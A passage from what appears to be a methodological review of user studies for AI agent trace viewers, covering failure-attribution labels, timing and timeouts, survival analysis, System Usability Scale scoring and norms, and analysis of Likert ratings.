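Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, examined 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the labels uncertain in 14. The labels are supposed to identify a decisive error, the earliest wrong step that, if corrected, would have led the run to succeed. Ma and colleagues found three reasons why this definition was hard to apply, and some cases had more than one:

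- **Several attempts in one run (nine cases).** In one run the agents made four plans. They tried to find a web page by scrolling, then tried a calendar, and each attempt had its own mistakes.
- **Shared responsibility (five cases).** In the same run, the directing agent told another agent to click on a control that did not exist. The second agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
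- **No clear error at the labelled step (seven cases).** Ma and colleagues simply could not see what the annotators had objected to.

Uncertain labels can change which of two systems looks better. Ma and colleagues asked two language models to identify the step that caused a failure. On the 15 cases with clear labels, GPT-5 was right 53% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. On the 14 cases with uncertain labels, GPT-5 was right 7% of the time and GPT-4o 24%. These samples are small, but a user study with an uncertain answer key could likewise rank two tools wrongly.

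*DoVer* (ICLR 2026) calls naming a single step or agent as the cause of a failure "often ill-posed", because several separate interventions can each repair the same failed run. In the rainfall trace, for example, the agent would have given the right answer if its plan at step 2 had included a check for missing months, if it had noticed the gap at step 4, or if its script had divided by the number of rows at step 5. Someone who names step 2 has found a real way to prevent the failure, even though the plan was not exactly wrong.

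Ma and colleagues propose a system that tests a suspected cause of failure. It edits an instruction or plan at the suspected step, reruns the agents from there three times, and counts the cause as validated if at least two runs succeed. On the GAIA cases from Who&When, it validated 16 of 99 suspected causes, partly validated five and refuted 21. The other 57 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the edited instruction.

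A successful rerun is good evidence that an edit helps, but weaker evidence about what caused the original failure, because a new plan can avoid a fault without correcting it. The agents may also succeed by luck. If they have a 30% chance of success on each run without any edit, they will succeed in at least two of three runs 22% of the time. Rerunning the original instructions several times would show how often the agents succeed without the edit.

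User studies can avoid the problem by asking participants to name one change that would have led to the right answer, rather than the step that caused the failure. Researchers can then test each proposal by rerunning the agents, which requires computing time and a system that can restart from the middle of a run.

Researchers can use fewer resources by showing the trace to several experts and accepting every answer they can defend. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats disagreement between annotators as useful information rather than noise. If three of five experts name step 4 and two name step 2, a participant who names either should get credit.

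### Planted faults

Researchers can also create the fault themselves. For example, they could give the agent a complete rainfall file, check that it reliably gets the right answer, then delete the row for August and run it again. If the agent now fails in most runs, they know the missing row caused the failures. XAgen's deliberately flawed workflows also had known faults.

If researchers plant a fault by deleting a row of data, they know what triggered the failure, but people can still disagree about whether the agent should have noticed at step 3 or step 4. Researchers should therefore ask participants what was wrong with the data, because that question has one answer. The run may also contain faults that nobody planted, so a participant who reports a different fault isn't necessarily wrong.

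Planted faults can be unrealistic too. A developer who has built a warning for missing rows may be tempted to plant missing rows, which would make the test circular. A sensible study would use traces with planted faults to measure recall reliably, and traces with natural failures to test whether the tool helps with the confusing runs that developers have to debug.

### When the clock starts and stops

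Studies define the start and end of completion time differently. Timing can start when the trace opens or when the question appears. This matters most when a participant answers several questions about one trace, because the time for the first answer may include most of the reading. Yan and colleagues asked one question about each trace in the VibeTrace study, while Zhao and colleagues asked 14 or 15 in the AgentGUI study, so an average time per question means different things in the two studies.

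Timing can end when a participant chooses an answer or after they have explained it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the third study stopped timing at the yes-or-no answer, before participants rated their confidence or gave reasons, and the averages were 221 to 233 seconds. The second study included the time participants spent thinking aloud and writing their explanations, and the averages were 390 to 525 seconds. The tasks and interfaces also differed, but comparing completion times still requires checking what they include.

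Completion time should include waits that real users would also face, such as 20 seconds for a chatbot's reply, but not delays caused by failures of the study's own website. Thinking aloud slows people down, and may do so more with one interface than the other, so researchers who need precise times should save discussion until after the task.

### Slow answers and timeouts

Suppose five people try to answer a question with a new tool and five others try with a baseline. Each person has 300 seconds, and two of those using the baseline run out of time before answering.

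| | New tool | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times in seconds | 40, 50, 60, 80, 170 | 50, 60, 70, timeout, timeout |
| Solved | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean of solved attempts | 80 | 60 |
| Mean with timeouts as 300 | 80 | 156 |
| Geometric mean with timeouts as 300 | 70 | 114 |
| Median | 60 | 70 |

The baseline has the lower mean time for solved attempts because that mean leaves out the two people who struggled most with the baseline. The tool's mean includes the person who took 170 seconds, although someone equally slow might have failed with the baseline. A tool that helps more people finish can therefore look slower when a study reports only solved attempts.

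Counting each timeout as 300 seconds reverses the result. The resulting mean of 156 seconds fairly represents how long people worked within the limit, but it underestimates how long they would have needed to find the answer. It also depends on the limit. If the limit had been 600 seconds and the same two people had still timed out, the mean would have been 276 seconds.

The average baseline time on AgentLens task T6 likewise depends on what times, if any, it includes for the six people who failed.

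**Log times** reduce the influence of a few very slow answers. Completion times usually have a long upper tail because they can't fall below zero, but people who get stuck can take much longer than the rest. In the example, the 170-second answer raises the tool's mean to 80 seconds, although four of the five people took 80 seconds or less. To find the geometric mean, researchers average the logarithms of the times and convert the result back into seconds, which gives about 70 seconds for the tool.

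Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, so a drop from 200 seconds to 100 counts the same as a drop from 60 to 30. This suits reading tasks, since slow readers can save more seconds than fast ones. The mixed model for order effects also works with log times. If the coefficient for the tool is −0.69 with natural logarithms, people take about half as long with it, because e^−0.69 is about 0.5. Even with logarithms, researchers still have to enter some number for timeouts.

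Survival analysis can include participants who time out without inventing a finishing time for them. With a 300-second limit, a timeout shows only that the answer would have taken more than 300 seconds, and statisticians call such a time censored. The method comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long.

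The basic method is to plot the share of people who have not yet finished against time. The baseline's curve falls from 100% to 80% at 50 seconds, 60% at 60 seconds and 40% at 70 seconds, then stays at 40% until the 300-second limit. The new tool's curve reaches zero at 170 seconds. The median is the time at which the curve first falls to half or below, which is 60 seconds for the new tool and 70 for the baseline. The area under each curve up to the limit is the average time people worked before finishing or reaching the limit, which is again 80 seconds for the new tool and 156 for the baseline.

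The method is most useful when people drop out at different times. Suppose the person who needed 60 seconds with the baseline had lost their internet connection after 55 seconds. Four of the five people were still working after 50 seconds, so the curve is at 80%. When the next person finishes at 70 seconds, only three people are still being observed, so the curve falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. The estimate uses the 55 seconds observed for the person who dropped out, and researchers don't have to guess when that person would have finished.

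This works when a participant loses their connection, because the loss is unrelated to how well they were doing. It doesn't work when someone gives up because the task seems hopeless. Researchers should count that person's task as unsolved until the time limit. They should do the same for a wrong answer given after 20 seconds if the curve is meant to show how long people take to answer correctly.

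An average of successful attempts leaves out participants who did not finish, as the Graphectory Viewer times show. Three of the five participants finished all five tasks with the new tool, in an average of 6 minutes 47 seconds. The median for all five participants is higher, at 7 minutes 58 seconds, because the other two needed more than ten minutes. Nobody finished with the command-line viewer, so it has no average, and its median is more than ten minutes.

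### Speed and accuracy together

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. If a tool saves 30 seconds per question but accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, participants may have read less carefully because the display looked convincing. The tool would look like an improvement if the study measured only completion time.

Gyevnar and Towers describe time as easy to measure but very noisy, and not necessarily related to how effective an explanation is. They suggest checking whether correct and incorrect answers take different amounts of time.

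The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* is a good example of why both measures are necessary. It compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done:

| Summary | Correct judgements | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 77% | 525 s |

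The most accurate format was also the slowest. Each format had its own tasks, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks. If the formats themselves do differ in accuracy and speed, the best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. An extra two minutes is probably worthwhile before an expensive purchase, but not when checking restaurant recommendations.

Researchers should report accuracy and time separately, because combining them into correct answers per minute can hide differences in accuracy. The flowchart and the checklist both score about 0.09 on this measure, although their accuracy differs by 20 points. The combined measure also rewards guessing, since someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question every five seconds would average six correct answers per minute. Researchers should also tell participants in advance how to balance speed and accuracy, for example by asking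 them to work quickly but answer only when they are fairly sure.

When participants are both more accurate and faster with the same system, a trade-off between speed and accuracy can't explain the result. This was the case for AgentGUI, and VibeTrace's trace-reading study is a larger example.

Yan and colleagues made two versions of their ten-question questionnaire. Each version showed five of the trace excerpts in VibeTrace's format and the other five as OpenCode's native log. Each of the 20 participants completed one randomly assigned version, so nobody read the same excerpt twice.

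Participants gave 100 answers with each format and were correct 95% of the time with VibeTrace and 76% with the log (p < 0.01). They took 56% less time with VibeTrace, averaging 44.0 seconds compared with 99.7 seconds with the log (p < 0.001).

Yan and colleagues tested the time difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the participants' differences by size and compares the ranks in each direction. The reported test statistic of 3.92 is the largest possible for 20 people, so every participant must have been faster on average with VibeTrace.

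Accuracy with VibeTrace was close to the maximum. Participants made five mistakes in total, so at least 15 of the 20 answered all their VibeTrace questions correctly. These questions would be too easy for comparing VibeTrace with an even better tool.

The excerpts were also short enough for people to answer in a minute or two. VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, which helps when an agent's command returns an error. The marking would not help with the rainfall trace, where every tool call succeeded, and the paper does not report how many of the ten questions were about mistakes that produced no error.

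## What the System Usability Scale shows

Accuracy and completion time measure how well people perform with a tool, but people can perform well with a tool they dislike. The international standard ISO 9241 defines usability as a combination of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. According to *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability*, an essay on this definition, researchers typically measure effectiveness by completed tasks, efficiency by time, and satisfaction by a questionnaire such as SUS.

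### Ten statements and one score

Brooke (1995), in *SUS*, introduced the questionnaire as a "quick and dirty" scale. According to *The System Usability Scale* (Lewis, 2018), a review of later research, Brooke was working at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation in 1984 when he wrote 50 statements and had 20 colleagues respond to them after using two programs, one known to be easy to use and the other difficult. The ten statements that best separated the two programs became SUS.

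The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. Participants rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A positive statement scores the rating minus 1, and a negative statement scores 5 minus the rating, so each contributes 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

Here is one participant's questionnaire, with the statements shortened:

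| Statement | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. I would need a technical person's help | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
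| 8. It is awkward to use | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

This person's points add up to 27 out of a possible 40, and 27 × 2.5 = 67.5. The score doesn't mean that they completed 67.5% of their tasks or that 67.5% of users are satisfied. Someone who chooses 3, the neutral option, for every item scores 50. A group can average 67.5 if half its members score 95 and the other half 40.

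People who complete their tasks tend to give higher SUS scores, but in the studies Lewis reviewed, the correlation between SUS and task success was only 0.22 to 0.50, so success accounts for 5% to 25% of the variation in scores. *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009) mentions cases where people failed their tasks and still rated a product favourably. This could easily happen in a study of trace viewers, because participants often don't find out which of their answers were wrong.

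Mixing positive and negative statements is supposed to counteract a tendency to agree with everything, but it also causes mistakes. Lewis reports that, by one estimate, participants made errors on about 17% of the standard questionnaires in one survey, and that researchers had scored three of 27 donated data sets incorrectly. Forgetting to reverse the ratings for the negative statements in the example above would lower the score from 67.5 to 52.5.

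In a study with only eight participants, one who loves a tool but absent-mindedly answers 5 to everything will score it 50 instead of 100, which lowers the average by about six points. Researchers can prevent this by checking for contradictory answers before the participant leaves, or by using a version in which all ten statements are positive. In a comparison across seven websites, the positive version's average score did not differ significantly from the standard version's.

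### Benchmarks from other software

The usual benchmark for SUS is a mean of 68, which the usability researcher Jeff Sauro calculated from 446 studies with over 5,000 questionnaires. Bangor and colleagues found a similar mean of 69.5 in their 3,463 questionnaires. The two figures are not independent, though, because Sauro's collection included data from Bangor's group.

Sauro and Lewis used the combined data to convert study averages into percentiles. An average between 65.0 and 71.0 falls in the middle fifth of studies, and one above 84.0 falls in roughly the top 5%.

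Bangor and colleagues also asked 964 participants to choose an adjective for the product they had just rated. The mean SUS score was 35.7 among people who chose "poor", 50.9 for "OK", 71.4 for "good" and 85.5 for "excellent". An average product is therefore close to "good", and an "OK" product is well below average. Bangor and colleagues regretted including "OK", because some project teams took it to mean that a product needed no improvement.

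It is doubtful whether these norms suit tools for reading agent traces. Websites account for 41% of Bangor and colleagues' questionnaires, and mobile phones and automated telephone menus for another 17% each. Only 7% were about programs with a graphical interface. Average scores also differ a lot between products:

| Product | Mean SUS | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excel | 56.5 | Lewis |
| Business-to-business software | 67.6 | Lewis |
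| Programs with a graphical interface | 76.2 | Bangor and colleagues |
| Software for a company's internal use | 76.7 | Lewis |
| Google search | 92.7 | Lewis |

A trace viewer that scores 67.5 is average for business software, well below average for graphical programs and clearly better than Excel. Excel may be the most relevant comparison, since people also use it for complicated analysis, but a single product is a weak benchmark. Lewis recommends comparing a product with its competitors as well as with general norms, which for trace viewers would mean collecting SUS scores for the programs developers already use.

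Some statements also fit these tools poorly. A developer may want a debugger only when something goes wrong, so a low answer to "I would like to use it frequently" isn't necessarily a criticism. The statement about needing a technical person's help is odd for participants who are technical themselves. Lewis reports that researchers can drop any one statement and multiply the remaining points by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In a data set of 9,156 questionnaires, this changed the mean by less than one point. Without the first statement, the example would score 24 × 100/36 = 66.7.

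### Validation and newer questionnaires

HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, notes that Brooke's original paper reported no tests of reliability or validity. Later researchers have done most of this testing. The studies in Lewis's review found an average reliability of about 0.91, where 0.70 is usually acceptable, so the ten answers are highly consistent with each other. SUS scores also agree closely with other ratings of usability.

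This evidence comes mostly from ordinary products, and using SUS on an AI tool does not validate it for AI tools. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), for example, compares its tool's SUS scores with the general benchmark. Participants also rated separate statements about the AI's output, such as whether a generated summary accurately reflects the data. This is a sensible addition because SUS has no statement about whether users trust the output, and someone could find a trace viewer easy to use while doubting every summary in it.

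Other researchers have chosen different questionnaires. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) used the 16-item Chatbot Usability Questionnaire because it covers features of conversation that SUS leaves out, such as how well the system understands the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) proposes a questionnaire on how reliable people think a language model is. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review, lists several others designed for ChatGPT, on trust and other subjects.

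A good validation study for trace viewers would collect SUS scores from a few hundred people across several tools. Researchers could check whether the answers are as consistent as they are for other kinds of software, and whether tools that developers abandon score lower than tools they keep using. The same data would provide norms for trace viewers.

### AgentLens: an average score

AgentLens's mean SUS score of 67.5 is almost exactly the general average. Lu and colleagues called the score "exhilarating", but an average result better fits their other comment, that it was a reminder that the tool needed improvement.

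The paper does not report a standard deviation, so the precision of this average is unclear. In two large surveys of Gmail users that Lewis describes, individual scores had standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.9. If the scores from AgentLens's 14 participants had a similar standard deviation, say 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59 to 76. A tool scoring 59 is clearly below average, while one scoring 76 is better than about 70% of those in the norms.

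The choice of participants may have lowered the score. A sociology student with no simulation to analyse has little reason to agree with the first statement, that they would like to use AgentLens frequently. If the student answers 2 where a developer would answer 4, their score is five points lower for a reason unrelated to the interface.

Lu and colleagues also administered SUS differently from Bangor and colleagues, whose participants completed the questionnaire before any discussion with the moderator. AgentLens's participants filled it in during an interview and explained their ratings aloud, which may have made them more reluctant to criticise the tool in front of its developers.

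SUS does not measure cognitive load, the mental effort that a task requires, although Lu and colleagues write that it does. None of its statements is about how hard participants had to think, and the closest ones are about whether the system is unnecessarily complex or awkward. A viewer can be simple to operate even when the trace it displays is very hard to understand. To measure mental effort, researchers need a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX.

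A SUS score can't separate the difficulty of a tool from the difficulty of its subject. Several participants said that AgentLens required some technical knowledge, and one thought the main reason was the complexity of the simulated agents. Someone who agrees could reasonably answer on the SUS that they had to learn a lot before using the tool, even if a better interface would not have helped.

### VibeTrace: a high score from eight experts

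VibeTrace's mean SUS score was 85.9, close to the mean for products that people called "excellent". With eight participants and a standard deviation of 9.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78 to 94. Even the low end is well above 68, the commonly cited average SUS score, so the good result probably isn't due to chance differences between participants.

This method of calculating intervals can produce impossible values when the sample is small and the scores are high. If eight people had a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 12, the interval would extend to 102. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* discusses this problem for SUS scores and proposes other ways to report uncertainty.

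The interval is also valid only if the eight people are a random sample of the intended users. Yan and colleagues recruited experts with solid experience of coding agents, and three of the eight had built agents. Lewis reports that people with more experience of a product often rate it differently, so a developer new to coding agents might give VibeTrace a lower score. The researchers also helped participants install the tool, showed them an eight-minute video and let them ask questions throughout. The score is therefore better evidence of how experts rate VibeTrace with help available than of how someone who downloads it and uses it alone would rate it.

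VibeTrace scored 18 points higher than AgentLens on the SUS, but the scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and participants. VibeTrace's participants had a coding agent carry out two programming tasks. AgentLens's participants, many of them students, answered questions about a simulated town. A fair comparison would require similar people to use both tools for the same kind of work.

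### Why the baseline needs a score too

Neither study collected SUS scores for its baseline. The AgentLens baseline might have scored 55, which would make AgentLens's 67.5 a clear improvement, or it might have scored 75, because a map with a timeline is simple to operate even when it doesn't help people answer the questions. OpenCode's plain log could also have scored well, since experienced developers may be comfortable with it.

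The remedy is to give participants SUS after each condition. They should fill in the first questionnaire as soon as they finish their tasks, before they discuss the system with the researcher or see the second system. Replacing "system" in the questionnaire with the program's name avoids confusion about which one they are rating. The second questionnaire adds ten short answers to a session.

As with completion times, researchers can then subtract each person's baseline score from their score for the new tool, which removes much of the difference between generous and harsh raters. The analysis should include the same period and sequence terms.

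When each participant rates two systems, the scores are less suitable for comparison with general norms. Lewis warns that people comparing two products may rate the easier one slightly too high and the harder one slightly too low. Researchers can avoid this by using only each participant's rating of the first system they used, given before they saw the other. With 14 participants, that leaves seven scores for each system, so the comparison with norms will be rough.

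The SUS statement about how well a system's functions are integrated may make little sense for a chatbot. *Talk2X* (2025), which compares a chatbot with an ordinary website, deals with this by giving both groups a short general questionnaire, UMUX-Lite, and two further usability questions. Each group also answers questions suited to its own system, but only the shared questions support a direct comparison. A study comparing a chatbot, a trace viewer and a raw log could use the same design.

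### Can SUS measure learnability separately?

Yan and colleagues also split VibeTrace's SUS result into two scores, 89.4 for usability and 71.9 for learnability. The learnability score uses statements 4 (needing a technical person's help) and 10 (having to learn a lot first), and the usability score uses the other eight. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The overall score is their average, weighted by number of statements, (8 × 89.4 + 2 × 71.9)/10 = 85.9.

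This division comes from *The Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2009). Lewis and Sauro used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and statements 4 and 10 formed a separate group in two sets of data. *On the dimensionality of the System Usability Scale* (Borsci, Federici and Lauriola, 2009) reports the same grouping among 196 university users who answered an Italian version. Researchers could apparently get a second measure from the same SUS answers.

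Later studies did not consistently find this grouping, so Lewis and Sauro (2017), in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, tested it on 9,156 questionnaires from 112 studies. They compared three models using an index on which 0.90 or higher indicates a good fit. A model with one overall factor scored 0.80, and one with separate factors for usability and learnability scored 0.84. A model that separated the positive statements from the negative ones scored 0.96.

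Statements 4 and 10 are both negative, which may be why they seemed to belong together. The division between positive and negative statements probably reflects how people respond to wording, and it is little help in improving a product. Lewis and Sauro therefore recommend reporting a single overall score, even though the one-factor model had the worst fit of the three. The same advice appears on Sauro's website, MeasuringU, under the heading "Drop the Learnability factor".

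They make an exception only for fields where researchers have shown that the two groups reliably appear. Yan and colleagues cite only the 2009 paper, and their sample is far too small to show that the groups appear in their field. Lewis sets the minimum for factor analysis at five participants per statement, which is 50 people for the ten statements in SUS. VibeTrace's score of 71.9 is therefore not defensible as a separate measure of learnability.

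The answers to these statements can still be compared with those for other systems. A learnability score of 71.9 means that participants' average answer to the two statements was about 2.1, where 1 is the best possible. Lewis gives equations, based on 166 studies, that predict the average answer to each statement from the overall score. They predict an average of about 1.4 on these two statements for a system that scores 85.9, and 2.0 for one that scores 68. VibeTrace's participants thus rated it about the same as an average product on these two statements, although they rated it much more favourably on the others.

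With eight people this is only a rough estimate, but setup is a plausible cause. Several participants said in interviews that setting up VibeTrace, rather than its interface, was the main obstacle to using it for the first time. That could lead someone to agree that they needed technical help or had to learn a lot first. Yan and colleagues have since released a version that installs with a single command. Timing new users as they install it and answer their first question about a trace, without help, would be a much better measure of how easy VibeTrace is to learn than two questionnaire statements.

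## Likert questionnaires and workload ratings

SUS is a standard questionnaire, but most other ratings in studies of agent tools come from statements the researchers wrote themselves. These statements can cover things SUS leaves out, such as whether a summary was informative, but they are also easy to word in a way that almost guarantees a good result.

### Items and scales

A Likert item is a single statement, whereas a Likert scale is a group of items on the same subject whose answers researchers add up or average. Many people also call the row of possible answers a scale, so a "five-point Likert scale" may be a single item. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recommend calling the row of answers a response format.

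Chance has a large influence on a single answer, because a participant may hesitate between 3 and 4 or misread a word. If such errors are independent, averaging the answers to k items divides their typical size by √k, so four items halve it. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for anything as complex as trust or usability, each with five to nine possible answers. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the items share, such as one caused by politeness towards the researcher.

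Researchers should also check that the items belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with the Krippendorff's alpha that measures agreement between graders. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between items is 0.4, Cronbach's alpha is 0.73 for four items and 0.87 for ten. A long questionnaire can therefore exceed the usual minimum of 0.70 even if it covers several subjects. Factor analysis is a better test of whether the items measure the same thing, if enough people take part.

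Researchers can also use a scale that others have already validated. *BeauVis* (2022) presents a scale for how pleasing people find a visualisation. Its developers collected candidate terms from earlier research and asked 31 visualisation experts for more. *PREVis* (2024) covers how readable people find a visualisation, which they rate after using it for reading tasks. Its developers advise against averaging its four parts because each measures a different aspect of readability. Either scale could be useful for a trace viewer that draws charts, but neither includes items on whether the viewer helps people find out what an agent did wrong, so researchers who want to know that will probably have to write their own.

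### Eight statements about AgentLens

Lu and colleagues wrote eight items for AgentLens. The table gives shortened versions, with the number of participants who chose each answer; nobody chose 1 or 2.

| Statement | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The event summary is informative | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4.43 |
| 2. The cause trace is expected and credible | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 3. The hierarchy is well-structured and appropriately granular | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4.43 |
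| 4. The Outline View helps me analyse an agent's behaviour | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.64 |
| 5. The Outline View helps me understand interactions | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.71 |
| 6. The Monitor View helps me validate my observation | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.57 |
| 7. The Agent View helps me analyse an agent's characteristics | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.29 |
| 8. The Agent View helps me trace causes clearly | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4.57 |

Participants agreed or strongly agreed with the eight Likert statements about AgentLens in 107 of 112 answers. The mean rating was 4.46 out of 5, equivalent to 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the same participants gave the tool an average SUS score of 67.5 in the same interview. The questionnaires cover different things, so people may well have liked the features but found the tool as a whole awkward. The wording may also explain some of the gap, because all eight Likert statements are compliments, while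 half of the SUS statements are criticisms.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed with a version reworded to mean the opposite. As with SUS, the interview setting gave the AgentLens participants another reason to give favourable ratings.

Two of the statements also combine two claims. For example, a participant who found the cause trace credible but not what they had expected cannot answer statement 2 accurately.

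The ratings are hard to reconcile with some of the task results. All 14 participants agreed that the Outline View helped them understand interactions, but five of them failed to trace how a topic had spread, even with AgentLens. All 14 also agreed that the Agent View helped them trace causes, but five could not correctly explain why a group of agents had gathered. The participants may have answered sincerely, since a tool can help someone who still fails a task, but the ratings alone don't show that about a third of them failed each task.

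### Statements that fit both systems

Most of the eight statements make no sense for the baseline, which had no Outline View, Agent View or cause trace. Statements about what the participant was trying to do would fit both systems. For example:

| Original | Version for both systems |
| --- | --- |
| The Outline View helps me understand interactions among agents. | I could easily tell which agents had interacted. |
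| The Agent View helps me trace the event cause from the agent perspective with clarity. | It was hard to find out why an agent had done something. |

Participants would answer both after using each system, and the researchers would reverse the scores for the second. As with SUS, people may misread the negative statement. Disagreeing with it also doesn't always mean the same as agreeing with a positive one, and Schrum and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to include negative statements. Researchers could instead ask "How easy or hard was it to find out why an agent had done something?", with answers from "very hard" to "very easy". This is no longer a Likert item, but it doesn't give participants a statement to agree with.

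*HANSEL* (2026) is a good model for having participants rate both the tool and the baseline. The tool helps users check the answers of agents that browse the web. It picks out the pages an answer depends on, highlights the relevant passages and lets users interact with the live pages. The baseline was a typical chat interface with the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also included a step-by-step record of the agent's actions. Fourteen people used each interface for four of eight tasks, then rated both from 1 to 5 on the same five statements.

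| Statement | Baseline | HANSEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helped me understand how the agent arrived at the answer | 3.07 | 4.50 |
| Made it easy to verify the response | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Helped me identify potential problems | 2.57 | 4.00 |
| Helped me revise the response when it was wrong | 2.50 | 3.93 |
| Easy to learn and use | 2.93 | 4.71 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The low baseline ratings also show that people did not just agree with every statement, which the AgentLens questionnaire can't show.

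The last row is suspicious, though, because participants rated the baseline, an answer with some links, below the midpoint for being easy to learn and use, even though all of them had used chatbots before. They rated both interfaces at the end of the session and may have marked the baseline down by comparison, which Lewis warns can happen with SUS. Participants switched interfaces after every task, so collecting a rating of one system before they saw the other would have required a different design.

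### Can researchers average the answers?

Answers to a Likert item are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger or smaller than the step from "neutral" to "agree". Averaging the answers as numbers from 1 to 5 treats all steps as equal, and this can affect which system looks better.

Suppose ten people rate two tools. All give tool A a 4 ("agree"). Six give tool B a 5 ("strongly agree") and four give it a 3 ("neutral"). Tool B has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0. But if people feel that "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than to "neutral", 4.5 might represent it better than 4. Tool A would then have the higher average, 4.5 against 4.2.

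Schrum and colleagues review the long dispute over averaging Likert answers. Critics argue that means and standard deviations have no clear meaning for ordinal data, but a well-known study concluded that the F test, which compares means, is robust enough to use on single items with enough answer options. One later simulation found that comparing means works for symmetrical answers but not for skewed ones. Another found that with 5 to 15 participants, the t-test gave more false positives than the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Studies of agent tools often have both small samples and answers that cluster at 4 and 5.

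Researchers disagree much less about how to analyse full scales. The sum of several items has many more possible values than a single item, and the usual tests work reasonably well on it. Schrum and colleagues therefore recommend analysing scales rather than single items, and using non-parametric tests, such as the Wilcoxon test, if there is any doubt.

The signed-rank test still relies partly on an assumption about distances, because it counts a change from 2 to 4 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. If 11 of 12 people rate the new tool higher and one rates it lower, the test gives p = 0.006.

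An average can also hide disagreement between participants. The first, third and fourth rows below are real answers about AgentLens, and the second is invented.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause trace (statement 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.00 | 4 |
| Invented item | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Monitor View (statement 6) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.57 | 5 |
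| Agent View and causes (statement 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4.57 | 5 |

The small difference between the last two rows hardly matters, but the first two rows would lead to different decisions. In the invented case, four of 14 people reject the feature, and a developer should find out why before doing anything else. Many statisticians prefer the median for ordinal data, but here it makes the invented item look better than the real one. The problem is visible only in the counts, and Lu and colleagues deserve credit for publishing theirs.

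### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression is a way to analyse such answers without assuming equal steps. The model assumes that each person has an opinion somewhere on a continuous line, and that four cut-points divide the line into the five possible answers. Someone whose opinion lies between the third and fourth cut-points answers 4. The model estimates both the positions of the cut-points and how far the new tool shifts people's opinions:

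P(answer ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − b × tool − person)

τₖ is the kth cut-point, b is the effect of the tool, "tool" is 1 for the new tool and 0 for the baseline, and "person" adjusts for how generously or harshly each participant rates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the line into a probability.

Suppose the cut-points are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and opinions have a standard deviation of 1. If the average opinion is 0, the average answer is 3.0. Raising the average opinion to 1, 2 and 3 raises the average answer to 3.9, 4.6 and 4.9. Opinion improves by the same amount each time, but the average answer rises by 0.9 the first time and only 0.3 the last, because nobody can answer higher than 5. If people already like the baseline, the average answer will understate how much more they like the new tool.

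Comparing average answers can also suggest a difference in average opinion where none exists. Suppose people's underlying opinions average 1.5 for each of two systems, but people largely agree about the first (a standard deviation of 0.5) and disagree widely about the second (a standard deviation of 2). Their answers would average about 4.5 and 4.0, so people would seem to prefer the first system by half a point. An ordinal model can correct this if it allows the spread of opinions to differ between systems.

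Ordinal regression needs enough data to estimate the cut-points. No AgentLens participant answered 1 or 2, so the lowest cut-points can't be estimated from the answers. Combining several items in one model helps, but with a dozen participants it is usually enough to report the counts and how many people rated each system higher. The choice of statistical method matters much less than whether participants rated the baseline at all. HANSEL's average rating for verification rose from 2.4 to 4.4, and a different spacing of the answers is very unlikely to reverse that lead.

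### How researchers use Likert data in practice

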